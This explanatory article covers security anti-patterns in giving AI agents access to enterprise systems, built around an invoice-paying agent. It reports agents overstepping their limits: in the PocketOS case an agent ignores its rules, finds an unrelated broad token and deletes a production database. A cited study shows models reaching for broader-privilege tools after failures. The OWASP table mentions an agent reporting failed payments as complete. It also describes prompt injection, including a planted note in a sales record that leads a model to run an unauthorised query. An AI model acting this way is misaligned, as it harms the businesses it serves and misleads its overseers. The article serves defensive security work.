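# Anti-patterns in giving AI agents access to enterprise systems: credentials, administrator accounts, tools, model output and approvals

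## How an agent reaches a business application

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. Companies connect agents to databases, payment systems and cloud applications, where they can change a customer's record, delete a table or send money. The same security failures in these connections recur from one company to the next. Software engineers call this kind of mistake an anti-pattern, meaning a common solution that looks sensible when someone adopts it but causes trouble later. Many of the anti-patterns with agents are old, such as shared passwords and accounts with far more rights than the work needs, but they now involve software whose next step nobody wrote in advance.

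OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices unusual details and asks someone about them. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing, all at software speed. It may therefore continue when the employee would have asked someone or the conventional software would have stopped.

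For example, a company might give an agent the work of an accounts-payable clerk. The agent reads supplier invoices that arrive by email, looks up the purchase order for each one and pays the invoice. This morning, a paper supplier emails invoice 7718, for €4,800, against purchase order 3302.

Similar products already exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the company's accounting software, Business Central, that monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from each PDF, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice record for a supervisor to review. Version 27.3 added matching against purchase orders, according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*. Microsoft's agent stops before the payment, and any new supplier it creates stays blocked until a person clears it. The company in the example also lets its agent pay.

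### The path of one payment

The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context (all the text the model works from), runs its tool calls and returns the results. The context already contains the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to pay invoices that match an order and refer anything odd to the finance team. When the email arrives, the harness adds its text and the contents of the PDF to the context, so the supplier's words and the company's are now parts of one text. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can add to that text, which is one reason Microsoft advises customers to keep the monitored mailbox internal, so that an employee sees each invoice first.

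The model cannot pay anything, because all it produces is output for other software to act on. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness carries it out. For invoice 7718 the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
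    "supplier_id": "S-2041",
    "invoice": "7718",
    "purchase_order": "3302",
    "amount_eur": 4800.00
  }
}
```

A payment usually takes several rounds. The harness sends the model the context and a list of available tools, and the model returns a call to look up order 3302. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and sends everything back. The model then returns the payment call above. The loop ends when the model responds without calling another tool. Because each result is added to the context, a comment someone typed into the purchase order two months ago can influence the payment as much as the email does.

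This exchange depends on two design decisions by the company. The first is which tools to put on the list. The company can offer three narrow ones, or it can expose the accounting application's whole API, meaning every operation that other programs can request of it. The second is which values the model may fill in. In the call above, the model gives only a supplier number, and the application looks up the bank account in its own records. If the developers had added a field for the account number, the money would go to whatever account the model entered, unless a later step checked it.

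Many companies connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server offers tools and data to an agent. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the count that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the current version in July. In the example, the server would sit in front of the accounting application. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that contains the agent the host. The host opens a separate client for each server, and the host, not the model, is responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. A client requests the server's list of tools, receives a name, a description and an input format for each, and later sends the tool calls.

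Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list of tools a server offers may change over time. A company therefore has to decide whether an agent can use a new tool at once or only after someone reviews it. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can discover and invoke them from context. Servers *must* validate all inputs and control access. A person who can deny calls *should* always be in the loop, but in technical standards "should" marks a strong recommendation that a compliant product may leave out.

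The request does not yet prove who is asking, so the harness attaches a credential. This is typically an access token, a string that lets its holder use a service, ideally for a short time and with a limited scope. Because the harness can attach the token after the model has written the request, the token never needs to enter the context, where the model might repeat it in an email or a log. OpenAI recommends this separation. It also recommends that the harness exchange the task's general token for short-lived, narrower ones that fit a specific resource and action. The agent's access depends on the token, which may belong to an employee or to a service account, an account for software rather than a person. The token may let its holder pay matched invoices up to €10,000, or administer the entire ledger.

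The accounting application then checks whether the token is genuine (authentication) and whether its rights cover the requested operation (authorisation). Neither check establishes whether the payment is part of the agent's task. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be an approved one and the amount within the limit. Every component permits the payment, although nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. To catch this, the company needs a check that compares the payment with the agent's task and that the agent cannot alter. The check could run in a gateway, a service between the agent and the application that examines each call.

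If the checks pass, the application instructs the bank and €4,800 leaves the account. Any human approval has to come before this point, and its value depends on what the approver saw. Someone who clicks to approve "pay supplier invoice" has not approved a specific amount or account. A useful measure here is the "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI's guide defines as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For an agent with no approval step and no cap on total spending, that is the largest payment its token allows, multiplied by the number of times the loop runs before someone checks.

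### Why the model cannot be the security boundary

Rules in the system prompt are not a safe substitute for most of this engineering. A good model will nearly always follow a rule such as "Never pay an account that differs from the supplier's record", but it receives that rule and the supplier's email in the same form. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text in something the agent reads as if it were an instruction.

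*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and it draws no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to its employer's instructions or by marking the supplier's text as data, but neither method builds that distinction into the underlying mechanism. David C therefore calls the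 model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its rights for them, and argues for deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

In a test by Reco, a security vendor, a system prompt failed in this way. The prompt told Anthropic's Fable model to treat the contents of record fields as passive data, never to follow instructions in them and to flag any attempt. A note in a sales record contained an instruction to look up another company's deals. The model ran the query and presented it to the user as a helpful check that they would not "step on an existing deal". This is a single result from a company that sells protection, and it doesn't show how often such attacks work.

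*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against its predecessor. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with a web browser.

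Even success rates this low don't justify relying on the model alone, partly because the attacker chooses how often to try. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, and assuming for simplicity that attempts are independent, 200 emails give a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, that at least one gets through. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Better models usefully reduce the number of bad requests that reach the payment system, but they cannot guarantee that a particular request is good. A payment limit in the accounting application can guarantee that no single payment exceeds a set amount.

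### Mistakes and attacks take the same route

A model might request a payment of €48,000 because of a hidden line in the PDF of invoice 7718, or because it misread a decimal separator in a PDF with no hidden text. In both cases the harness receives a well-formed tool call, attaches the same token and sends it to the same application. Nothing in the request shows which of the two causes produced it.

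A control at this point can work without distinguishing fraud from error. A rule that the amount must match purchase order 3302 stops both, whereas a filter that scans incoming email for suspicious phrases does not catch a misread decimal. OpenAI also considers both cases in its central question about any deployment, which asks what independent boundary limits the damage if the agent is "mistaken or manipulated". The purchase order rule will still allow a false invoice that happens to match a real order, and it does not protect the confidential contract that the agent read on the way and then quoted in a reply to the supplier.

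Agents make mistakes often enough to justify this design even if no one attacks them. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study from the data-security vendor Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They cleaned and sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand and verified 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, the agent did the damage with no outside attacker. PocketOS, a supplier of car-rental software, lost its production database in the best-known case. In a smaller case, closer to the invoice agent, a user asked a coding agent to close one cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly the whole balance, into another trading account.

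The figure of 188 is best taken as proof that the problem exists at some scale. Cyera sells products that address the problem, many of the cases are users' own reports on GitHub, and the published categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. The steep rise that Halamish and Tokarev found from December 2025 coincides with the spread of coding agents, so it may reflect more use and more reporting. Nobody knows how many agent actions went well in the same months, so the failure rate is unknown.

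### Who has catalogued the failures

The most widely used list comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit-led community whose "Top 10" lists have long served as a baseline in software security. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications that December, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners and a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) tie most of the entries to past incidents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly defines each entry. Applied to the invoice agent, the ten are as follows.

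| OWASP entry | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in a PDF redirects the agent to a different payee |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its ordinary payment tool to renew a contract |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A payment goes out under rights the agent inherited from a finance director |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered update changes the purchase-order tool |
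| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | A script the model wrote to read an invoice runs on the company's server |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier persists and colours later decisions |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from a "purchasing agent" confirms an order nobody placed |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong price spreads into the ledger, the stock system and the forecast |
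| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A fluent explanation persuades a clerk to approve a bad payment |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its task and reports failed payments as complete |

OWASP's list names the risks but doesn't cover how much work a company should give an agent. Two documents from 2026 differ on that question. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together and issued in May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. In one of its scenarios, an intruder uses a procurement agent's wide access to financial systems to alter contracts and approve payments. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want companies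 to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that companies ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could simply be dropped.

In its August guide, OpenAI, which sells agents to the companies it is advising, recommends starting with restricted access. A new deployment gets a clearly defined purpose and the access that purpose needs. The security team can consider widening the limits as it gathers evidence that they work. OpenAI also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push employees towards unsupervised tools, a risk the agencies give less weight in their advice.

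The agencies' advice overlaps with OpenAI's. Both recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing autonomy, and OpenAI's checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds. They differ on how much autonomy to allow for now. Read strictly, the agencies' advice would limit the invoice agent to drafting, which is roughly what Microsoft's product does. OpenAI's advice would let the agent process routine, matched invoices and send new commitments to a person, provided that tests with malicious documents and inappropriate tool calls had shown that the limits hold. Neither document gives a figure for how much evidence is enough.

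## Shared, borrowed and leftover credentials

The accounting application can identify its caller only by the credential in the request. The quickest way to connect a new agent is to reuse a credential that already works, such as the key from last year's reporting script or the login of the clerk who used to pay the invoices. Payments still go through with a reused credential, so nobody notices the mistake until something goes wrong. The company then needs to find out who or what made a request (attribution), cut off one agent without stopping anything else (separate revocation) and trust that the credential could not reach far beyond the agent's own work (containment).

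### One key for several agents

Suppose the company gives the same API key (a fixed string that identifies a program to a service) to the invoice agent, an expenses agent and a script that produces a nightly report. The accounting application logs that a program using this key paid €4,800 to the paper supplier, but not which program. If the invoice agent starts paying the same bill repeatedly, the finance team can stop it at the application only by cancelling the key, which also stops the expenses agent and the report. The invoice agent keeps paying while people hesitate to do that.

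Sharing a key also gives programs access they don't need. The reporting script only reads data, but the shared key has to allow everything that any of the three programs does, so a thief who copies it from the script's server can make payments.

Separate keys solve most of this with little effort, but a problem remains when one agent works for many people. If 30 clerks use the same agent and the application receives only the agent's identity, the application's audit log cannot show which clerk the agent acted for. *Secure Authentication Design for AI Agents* (Topol, Koumpan and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem among the anti-patterns it describes for agents in finance.

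### An employee's session token

A company can close that gap by running the agent under the login of the person who asked. When a clerk signs in, the application gives her browser a session token, which stands in for her password until she signs out or the token expires. If the harness reuses that token, the agent needs no setup and can read and change only what she can. This is an advantage over a service account with wide access, which might show a junior clerk the directors' expenses.

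But the application can no longer distinguish the clerk from the agent. The log lists her as having paid invoice 7718, even if she has never heard of it. Ending the session to stop the agent locks her out too. The agent can also do everything else she can do in the application, which may include approving its own requests, in which case the approval step provides no independent check.

Topol and colleagues describe an even weaker arrangement, in which the software skips the token and lets the model infer who the user is from the conversation. Someone who claims to be Bob Smith then gets Bob Smith's access. If the agent reads a public mailbox, anyone could do this by email.

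### A token forwarded to another service

The invoice agent reaches the accounting application through an MCP server, so each payment involves two connections. The harness sends a token to the server, and the server needs a credential for the application. The lazy solution is for the server to forward the harness's token. This works only if the application accepts tokens that the company issued for a different service.

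An application that does so will accept the token from anyone who has received it. Suppose the agent also looks up exchange rates from an outside service, and the harness sends that service the same general token. An intruder who controls the service can then send the token to the accounting application and request a payment. Containment has failed because the company's money is now only as well protected as the least secure service the agent uses. Attribution also suffers because the log records the token's original holder, not the service that sent the request.

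To prevent this, the token needs an audience field that names the service that may accept it, and every service has to reject tokens meant for another. MCP acquired this rule in stages, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The first version, in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to an account without knowing its password. The June 2025 revision added the audience check and forbade servers to forward a client's token, so a server that has to call another service needs a second token of its own. Of the 119 OAuth-protected servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth, 81 connected to another service.

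### Secrets in the model's context

Some developers put the credential into the text the model reads. They write an API key into the system prompt and tell the model to include it in each tool call, or they add a token field to the tool's input format for the model to fill in. Users do much the same when they paste a key into a chat so that a task can proceed.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where copies of such a key may end up: the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code that the model writes and error messages. Most of these exist to keep information and make it easy to retrieve. Any copy may leak later, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF might cause the model to reveal the copy in its context. The main loss is that the company can no longer contain the key, because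 nobody can list all the places it has reached. The company can still revoke the key if somebody notices the leak.

Even without an attacker, a model may garble a token or use the wrong one because its output varies, as Topol and colleagues point out. They also advise against letting the model choose between a read-only account and one that can make changes, since an agent that can use the stronger account at any time effectively always has that account's rights.

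### A long-lived token on disk: PocketOS

An agent may be able to reach credentials that are not in the model's context. Coding agents run commands on a developer's computer and can open its files, which may include tokens from earlier jobs. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in the MCP configuration files it studied. It noted that the documentation for MCP servers often includes instructions to put secrets there. Leaked secrets also tend to stay valid. More than 64 per cent of those GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

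A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used one such token to delete the production database of PocketOS, which supplies car-rental software, on Friday 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

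The token's actual reach was far wider. According to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, it had account scope, Railway's broadest level, which covers everything in every workspace the account belongs to (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request with the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the production volume. The token was genuine and its rights covered the operation, so the API deleted the volume at once, as it would have for a deployment script. Anyone deleting the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but this older API route had no delay.

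According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own instructions both prohibited destructive steps unless the agent was asked to take them, but the agent deleted the data anyway. PocketOS resorted to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, while renters arrived to collect their cars, Crane helped the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data.

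Railway did recover the data. The deletion had also affected the ordinary backups, making them look unavailable, but Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes from when Railway got in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday.

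Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one in effect gave administrator access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation partly supports both. A workspace token covers one workspace and a project token covers a single environment, such as staging, so Crane was wrong about environments. But apart from OAuth, which Railway intends for third-party applications, the documentation offers no way to restrict a token to one kind of operation. On Railway's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* and learned that there was none. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its production services, even a project token that could manage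 them could probably have been used to delete the production database.

Within days, Railway changed its API so that a volume deleted through it can be recovered for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer what each token can access. Railway now recommends its MCP server for agents. The user signs in through a browser, selects the workspaces and projects, and receives a short-lived token that is never stored in a file. The 48-hour delay alone would have saved PocketOS's data, but it would not stop another agent that found an account token from copying customer records or changing a live service.

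### Tokens that a supplier holds: Salesloft Drift

A supplier may also store a company's tokens on its own servers, where the company can neither protect them nor see who uses them. Drift, a chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let it work with its customers' data in Salesforce. An intruder obtained these tokens and used them from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tokens were genuine, so the theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or on a model's mistake.

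Google's analysts concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, which included customer support cases, the intruder searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data platform. People paste such secrets into business records when they ask a colleague or a supplier for help. An agent that reads those records will bring the secrets into its context, even if its developers have kept its own token out.

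On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, including refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Because the tokens all belonged to one identifiable application, the companies could revoke them without revoking the credentials of unrelated programs. But this was 12 days after the intruder's first known use of the tokens. On 9 August, the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. By 28 August, Google was advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

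OAuth made revocation manageable here but did not contain the theft. A company that connects an invoice agent through an outside supplier should therefore find out which tokens the supplier keeps, how long they last and whether they permit bulk exports.

### How common static and shared keys are

Zhou and colleagues provide the best measurement because they examined what servers accept rather than relying on companies' answers. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. They confirmed 7,973 live servers this way and found one false positive when they checked 100 by hand.

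| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 41% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29% |

Just under half of the servers that required a credential relied on a static one. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer-management system, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records.

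A static token may also offer little protection. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which audited a smaller sample, found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. In the static-token deployments it reported as vulnerable, the token was often predictable or empty. OAuth does not guarantee protection either. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw in how they registered clients or handled logins, with 325 flaws in total. The researchers could fully test only those 119 servers, so the result does not give a reliable rate for all 2,428.

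Both studies cover only servers that anyone on the internet can reach, which would exclude a well-protected server in front of a company's accounts. They also cannot detect whether several agents share a key. The evidence on sharing comes from surveys. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Of these, 43 per cent said that their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31 per cent said that agents operated under human identities, and 68 per cent could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. In another of its surveys, 44 per cent of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and only 28 per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all environments.

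Companies that sell identity products commissioned both surveys, and Aembit, which paid for the January one, also helped to write its questions. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes another survey, of 400 security leaders for the vendor Akeyless, which found that every organisation used persistent credentials for its agents. That result needs more caution, because the survey counted OAuth tokens and service accounts as persistent, so even a careful organisation could fall into that group. Its finding that only 45 per cent used any short-lived credentials is more informative.

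### A separate identity for the invoice agent

A better design starts by giving the invoice agent a workload identity, which identifies one particular piece of running software. The platform that runs the agent checks which program it has started, then issues a matching cryptographic credential and renews it automatically, so developers have no password to store or share. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for workload identity, would give the agent a name such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/invoice`.

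This identity establishes which agent is calling, but not for whom it is working. Suppose that a clerk, Marta Weiss, signs in each morning and starts the payment run. Her sign-in gives the harness a token that identifies her and that the accounting application will not accept. When the model requests the payment for invoice 7718, the harness sends the company's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, a request with four parts:

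- Weiss's token, as the subject for whom the agent acts
- the agent's workload credential, as the actor
- the address of the accounting application, as the service that will receive the new token
- the operation the agent needs, which is creating a payment

RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines this procedure and calls it token exchange. RFC 8707, from the same year, defines how a program specifies the service for which it wants a token. The authorisation server checks that both credentials are genuine, that company policy allows this agent to act for Weiss and that Weiss may make payments herself. It then issues a signed token with contents like these:

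```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "marta.weiss",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/invoice" },
  "aud": "https://accounting.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796374800,
  "exp": 1796375100,
  "jti": "9f2c61d0"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | The person for whom the agent acts |
| `act` | The agent that makes the request |
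| `aud` | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The operation the token permits |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart |
| `jti` | A unique number for finding the token in the logs |

The accounting application can now log both Weiss and the agent. If the agent misbehaves, the security team disables its identity at the authorisation server. The agent then gets no more tokens, its last one expires within five minutes, and Weiss can keep working. If the harness sends the token to the exchange-rate service by mistake, that service cannot use it to make a payment, as long as the accounting application checks the `aud` field.

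RFC 8693 permits both delegation and impersonation, and leaves the choice to the company. With impersonation, the new token names only Weiss and has no `act` field, which would bring back the attribution problem of a borrowed session. The company therefore has to configure delegation explicitly and check the tokens its server issues. The MCP server in front of the accounting application also needs its own token. It can get one through another exchange, and the `act` field can then hold a nested record of the earlier actor.

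When an agent starts a task without a person's request, such as processing an incoming email, its token should name the agent alone as the subject. Entering the finance director's name just to fill a required field would create a false record.

Older business software often cannot accept such tokens. For these systems, Topol and colleagues suggest a token manager, a central module that controls a set of accounts, each restricted to one business unit and function. The token manager maps the user to the right account and gives the tool short-lived access. The company must then maintain many accounts, but no agent receives broad access. Since the application may record only the name of the functional account, the token manager has to log who was behind each request.

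The token issued for Weiss's payment run does not include the invoice number, 7718, or the amount, €4,800, so during the five minutes it is valid, it would also permit a payment of the wrong amount.

### Credential brokers and a test of one

In the design so far, the model never receives the token, but the harness still handles it. That is a weakness if the agent can run code or read files in the same environment. A credential broker removes the token from that environment by storing it in a separate service. The agent asks to use a named connection, such as "accounting", and the broker checks the destination, attaches the credential to the request and returns the response. An agent that searched its disk, as PocketOS's did, would not find a token held by the broker.

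Kenney and colleagues tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes it. In two experiments, they ran Python code in the company's sandbox with access to a single connection, first to FRED, a US economic data service, and then to GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each check in advance.

The code searched its environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and the addresses from which cloud servers can obtain their own credentials. It also sent requests to unrelated APIs and to three websites that return whatever they receive, which would have revealed any credential the vault had attached by mistake. All 16 checks that the researchers counted gave the expected result. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no GitHub credential, and the credential did not appear anywhere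 else they looked.

Only one of the two connections worked. FRED requires its key in the request URL, but the vault had been set up to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the call. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security checks because nothing had leaked.

The experiments show only that, in this configuration, ordinary code could not find the credential in the obvious places. They did not test redirects, which might carry a credential to another destination, or an attacker's attempts to manipulate a model. On the paper's own 25-point risk scale, the vault lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a broker will attach a valid credential to a harmful request if nothing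 else stops it. A broker also holds many credentials in one place, as Drift did, which makes it a more valuable target.

### Where the standards stand

Companies can already use token exchange and audience restrictions, but there is no agreed standard for combining them for agents. The US standards agency NIST began work on this in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. The project would cover agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

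The paper asked for advice on several unsolved problems, such as how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions and how to set minimal rights for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a conference talk by its co-author Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE offers a summary of the comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and invites more on a rolling basis. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as "planned".

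The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is also at an early stage. The main draft on the subject is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It describes how to apply OAuth and existing workload identity methods to agents, and defines no new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, and by September a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change substantially. The July version was classed as informational, a category the IETF uses for guidance rather than binding standards.

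## Agents that run with administrator rights

Suppose the company has followed all the advice on credentials. The invoice agent has its own identity, its tokens expire after five minutes and the model never sees them. But during setup, someone gave the agent's account the administrator role in the accounting application. Five minutes is long enough to create a supplier, raise the payment limit and send €48,000. The log will correctly name the agent, but the application will have accepted every request. The damage the agent can do depends on its account's rights. Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, an account gets only the rights its task needs.

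### How agents end up with too many rights

Salesforce's *5 AI Agent Pitfalls That Will Sink Your Agentic Enterprise* draws on more than 80 live deployments of its agent product, Agentforce. Salesforce calls excessive permissions the most significant security risk it has seen in agent development. Teams often gave the agent a copy of the System Administrator profile, or reused an existing integration's profile that had the "Modify All Data" permission. Placing the agent in the main role hierarchy also gave it broad access to records through inherited sharing rules. Salesforce doesn't give a count for any of these mistakes.

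Developers give agents administrator rights for convenience, since an account that can do everything never runs into a permission error. This is more tempting with agents than with ordinary scripts. A developer who writes a payment script knows which operations it will call and can grant exactly those. An agent may need a credit note for one invoice and a delivery record for the next, so the developer has to guess, and errs on the side of granting too much. Testing doesn't reveal the excess, because only missing rights cause errors. A developer who keeps adding rights until the errors stop won't notice having added too many.

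An agent can also get broad rights from the login of the person who built it. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists this among ten common mistakes the company sees in agents built with its low-code tool. An employee connects the agent under her own login for testing and then publishes it unchanged, so everyone who uses the agent inherits her permissions. If a finance director publishes an agent for invoice questions this way, each clerk who uses it can reach the ledger with the director's rights. Copilot Studio now uses the end user's credentials by default and warns anyone who changes the setting. Administrators can also control whether builders may use their own credentials, according to Microsoft's documentation.

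Excessive access can look harmless. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give as examples a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

To avoid these problems, Salesforce recommends creating a new profile with no access, then adding access only to the objects and fields that the agent's actions require. Each failed call then identifies a missing right that someone can approve or refuse, so developers don't have to grant everything to fix it. The invoice agent would get permission to read purchase orders and create payments. It would not need to read suppliers' bank details, because the application fills those in.

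### Whether agents leave spare rights unused

Broad access would matter less if a good model used only the rights it needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether 11 models did so in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent one task and six tools, three with narrow rights and three with broader ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 (also one of the 11 models tested) and then human reviewers had confirmed that each tool could complete the task. The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that broader rights would not fix.

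Six of the 11 models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failed calls made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database hit a credential mismatch and then looked for a token to get past it.

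The test is strict. It counts a broader tool as unnecessary until every narrow one has been tried, and a human technician might also switch to a broader tool after two connection errors. Even so, the results show that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but much less once calls began to fail. An agent is therefore most likely to use its excess rights after something has gone wrong.

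### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its rights while doing exactly what a user asked. Pillar Security's *Privilege Amplification via Confused-Deputy Agent* gives the example of an analyst with no access to personnel data who asks a shared research assistant about pay. Step by step, this might happen as follows:

1. A junior analyst, who cannot open the payroll system, asks the assistant to summarise the company's salary bands. The assistant can read every internal system because it indexes them all.
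2. The model treats this as an ordinary research request and writes a tool call that queries the payroll system.
3. The harness attaches the assistant's own token.
4. The payroll system confirms that the token is genuine and that the assistant may read payroll data, and returns the records.
5. The assistant writes a clear summary for the analyst.

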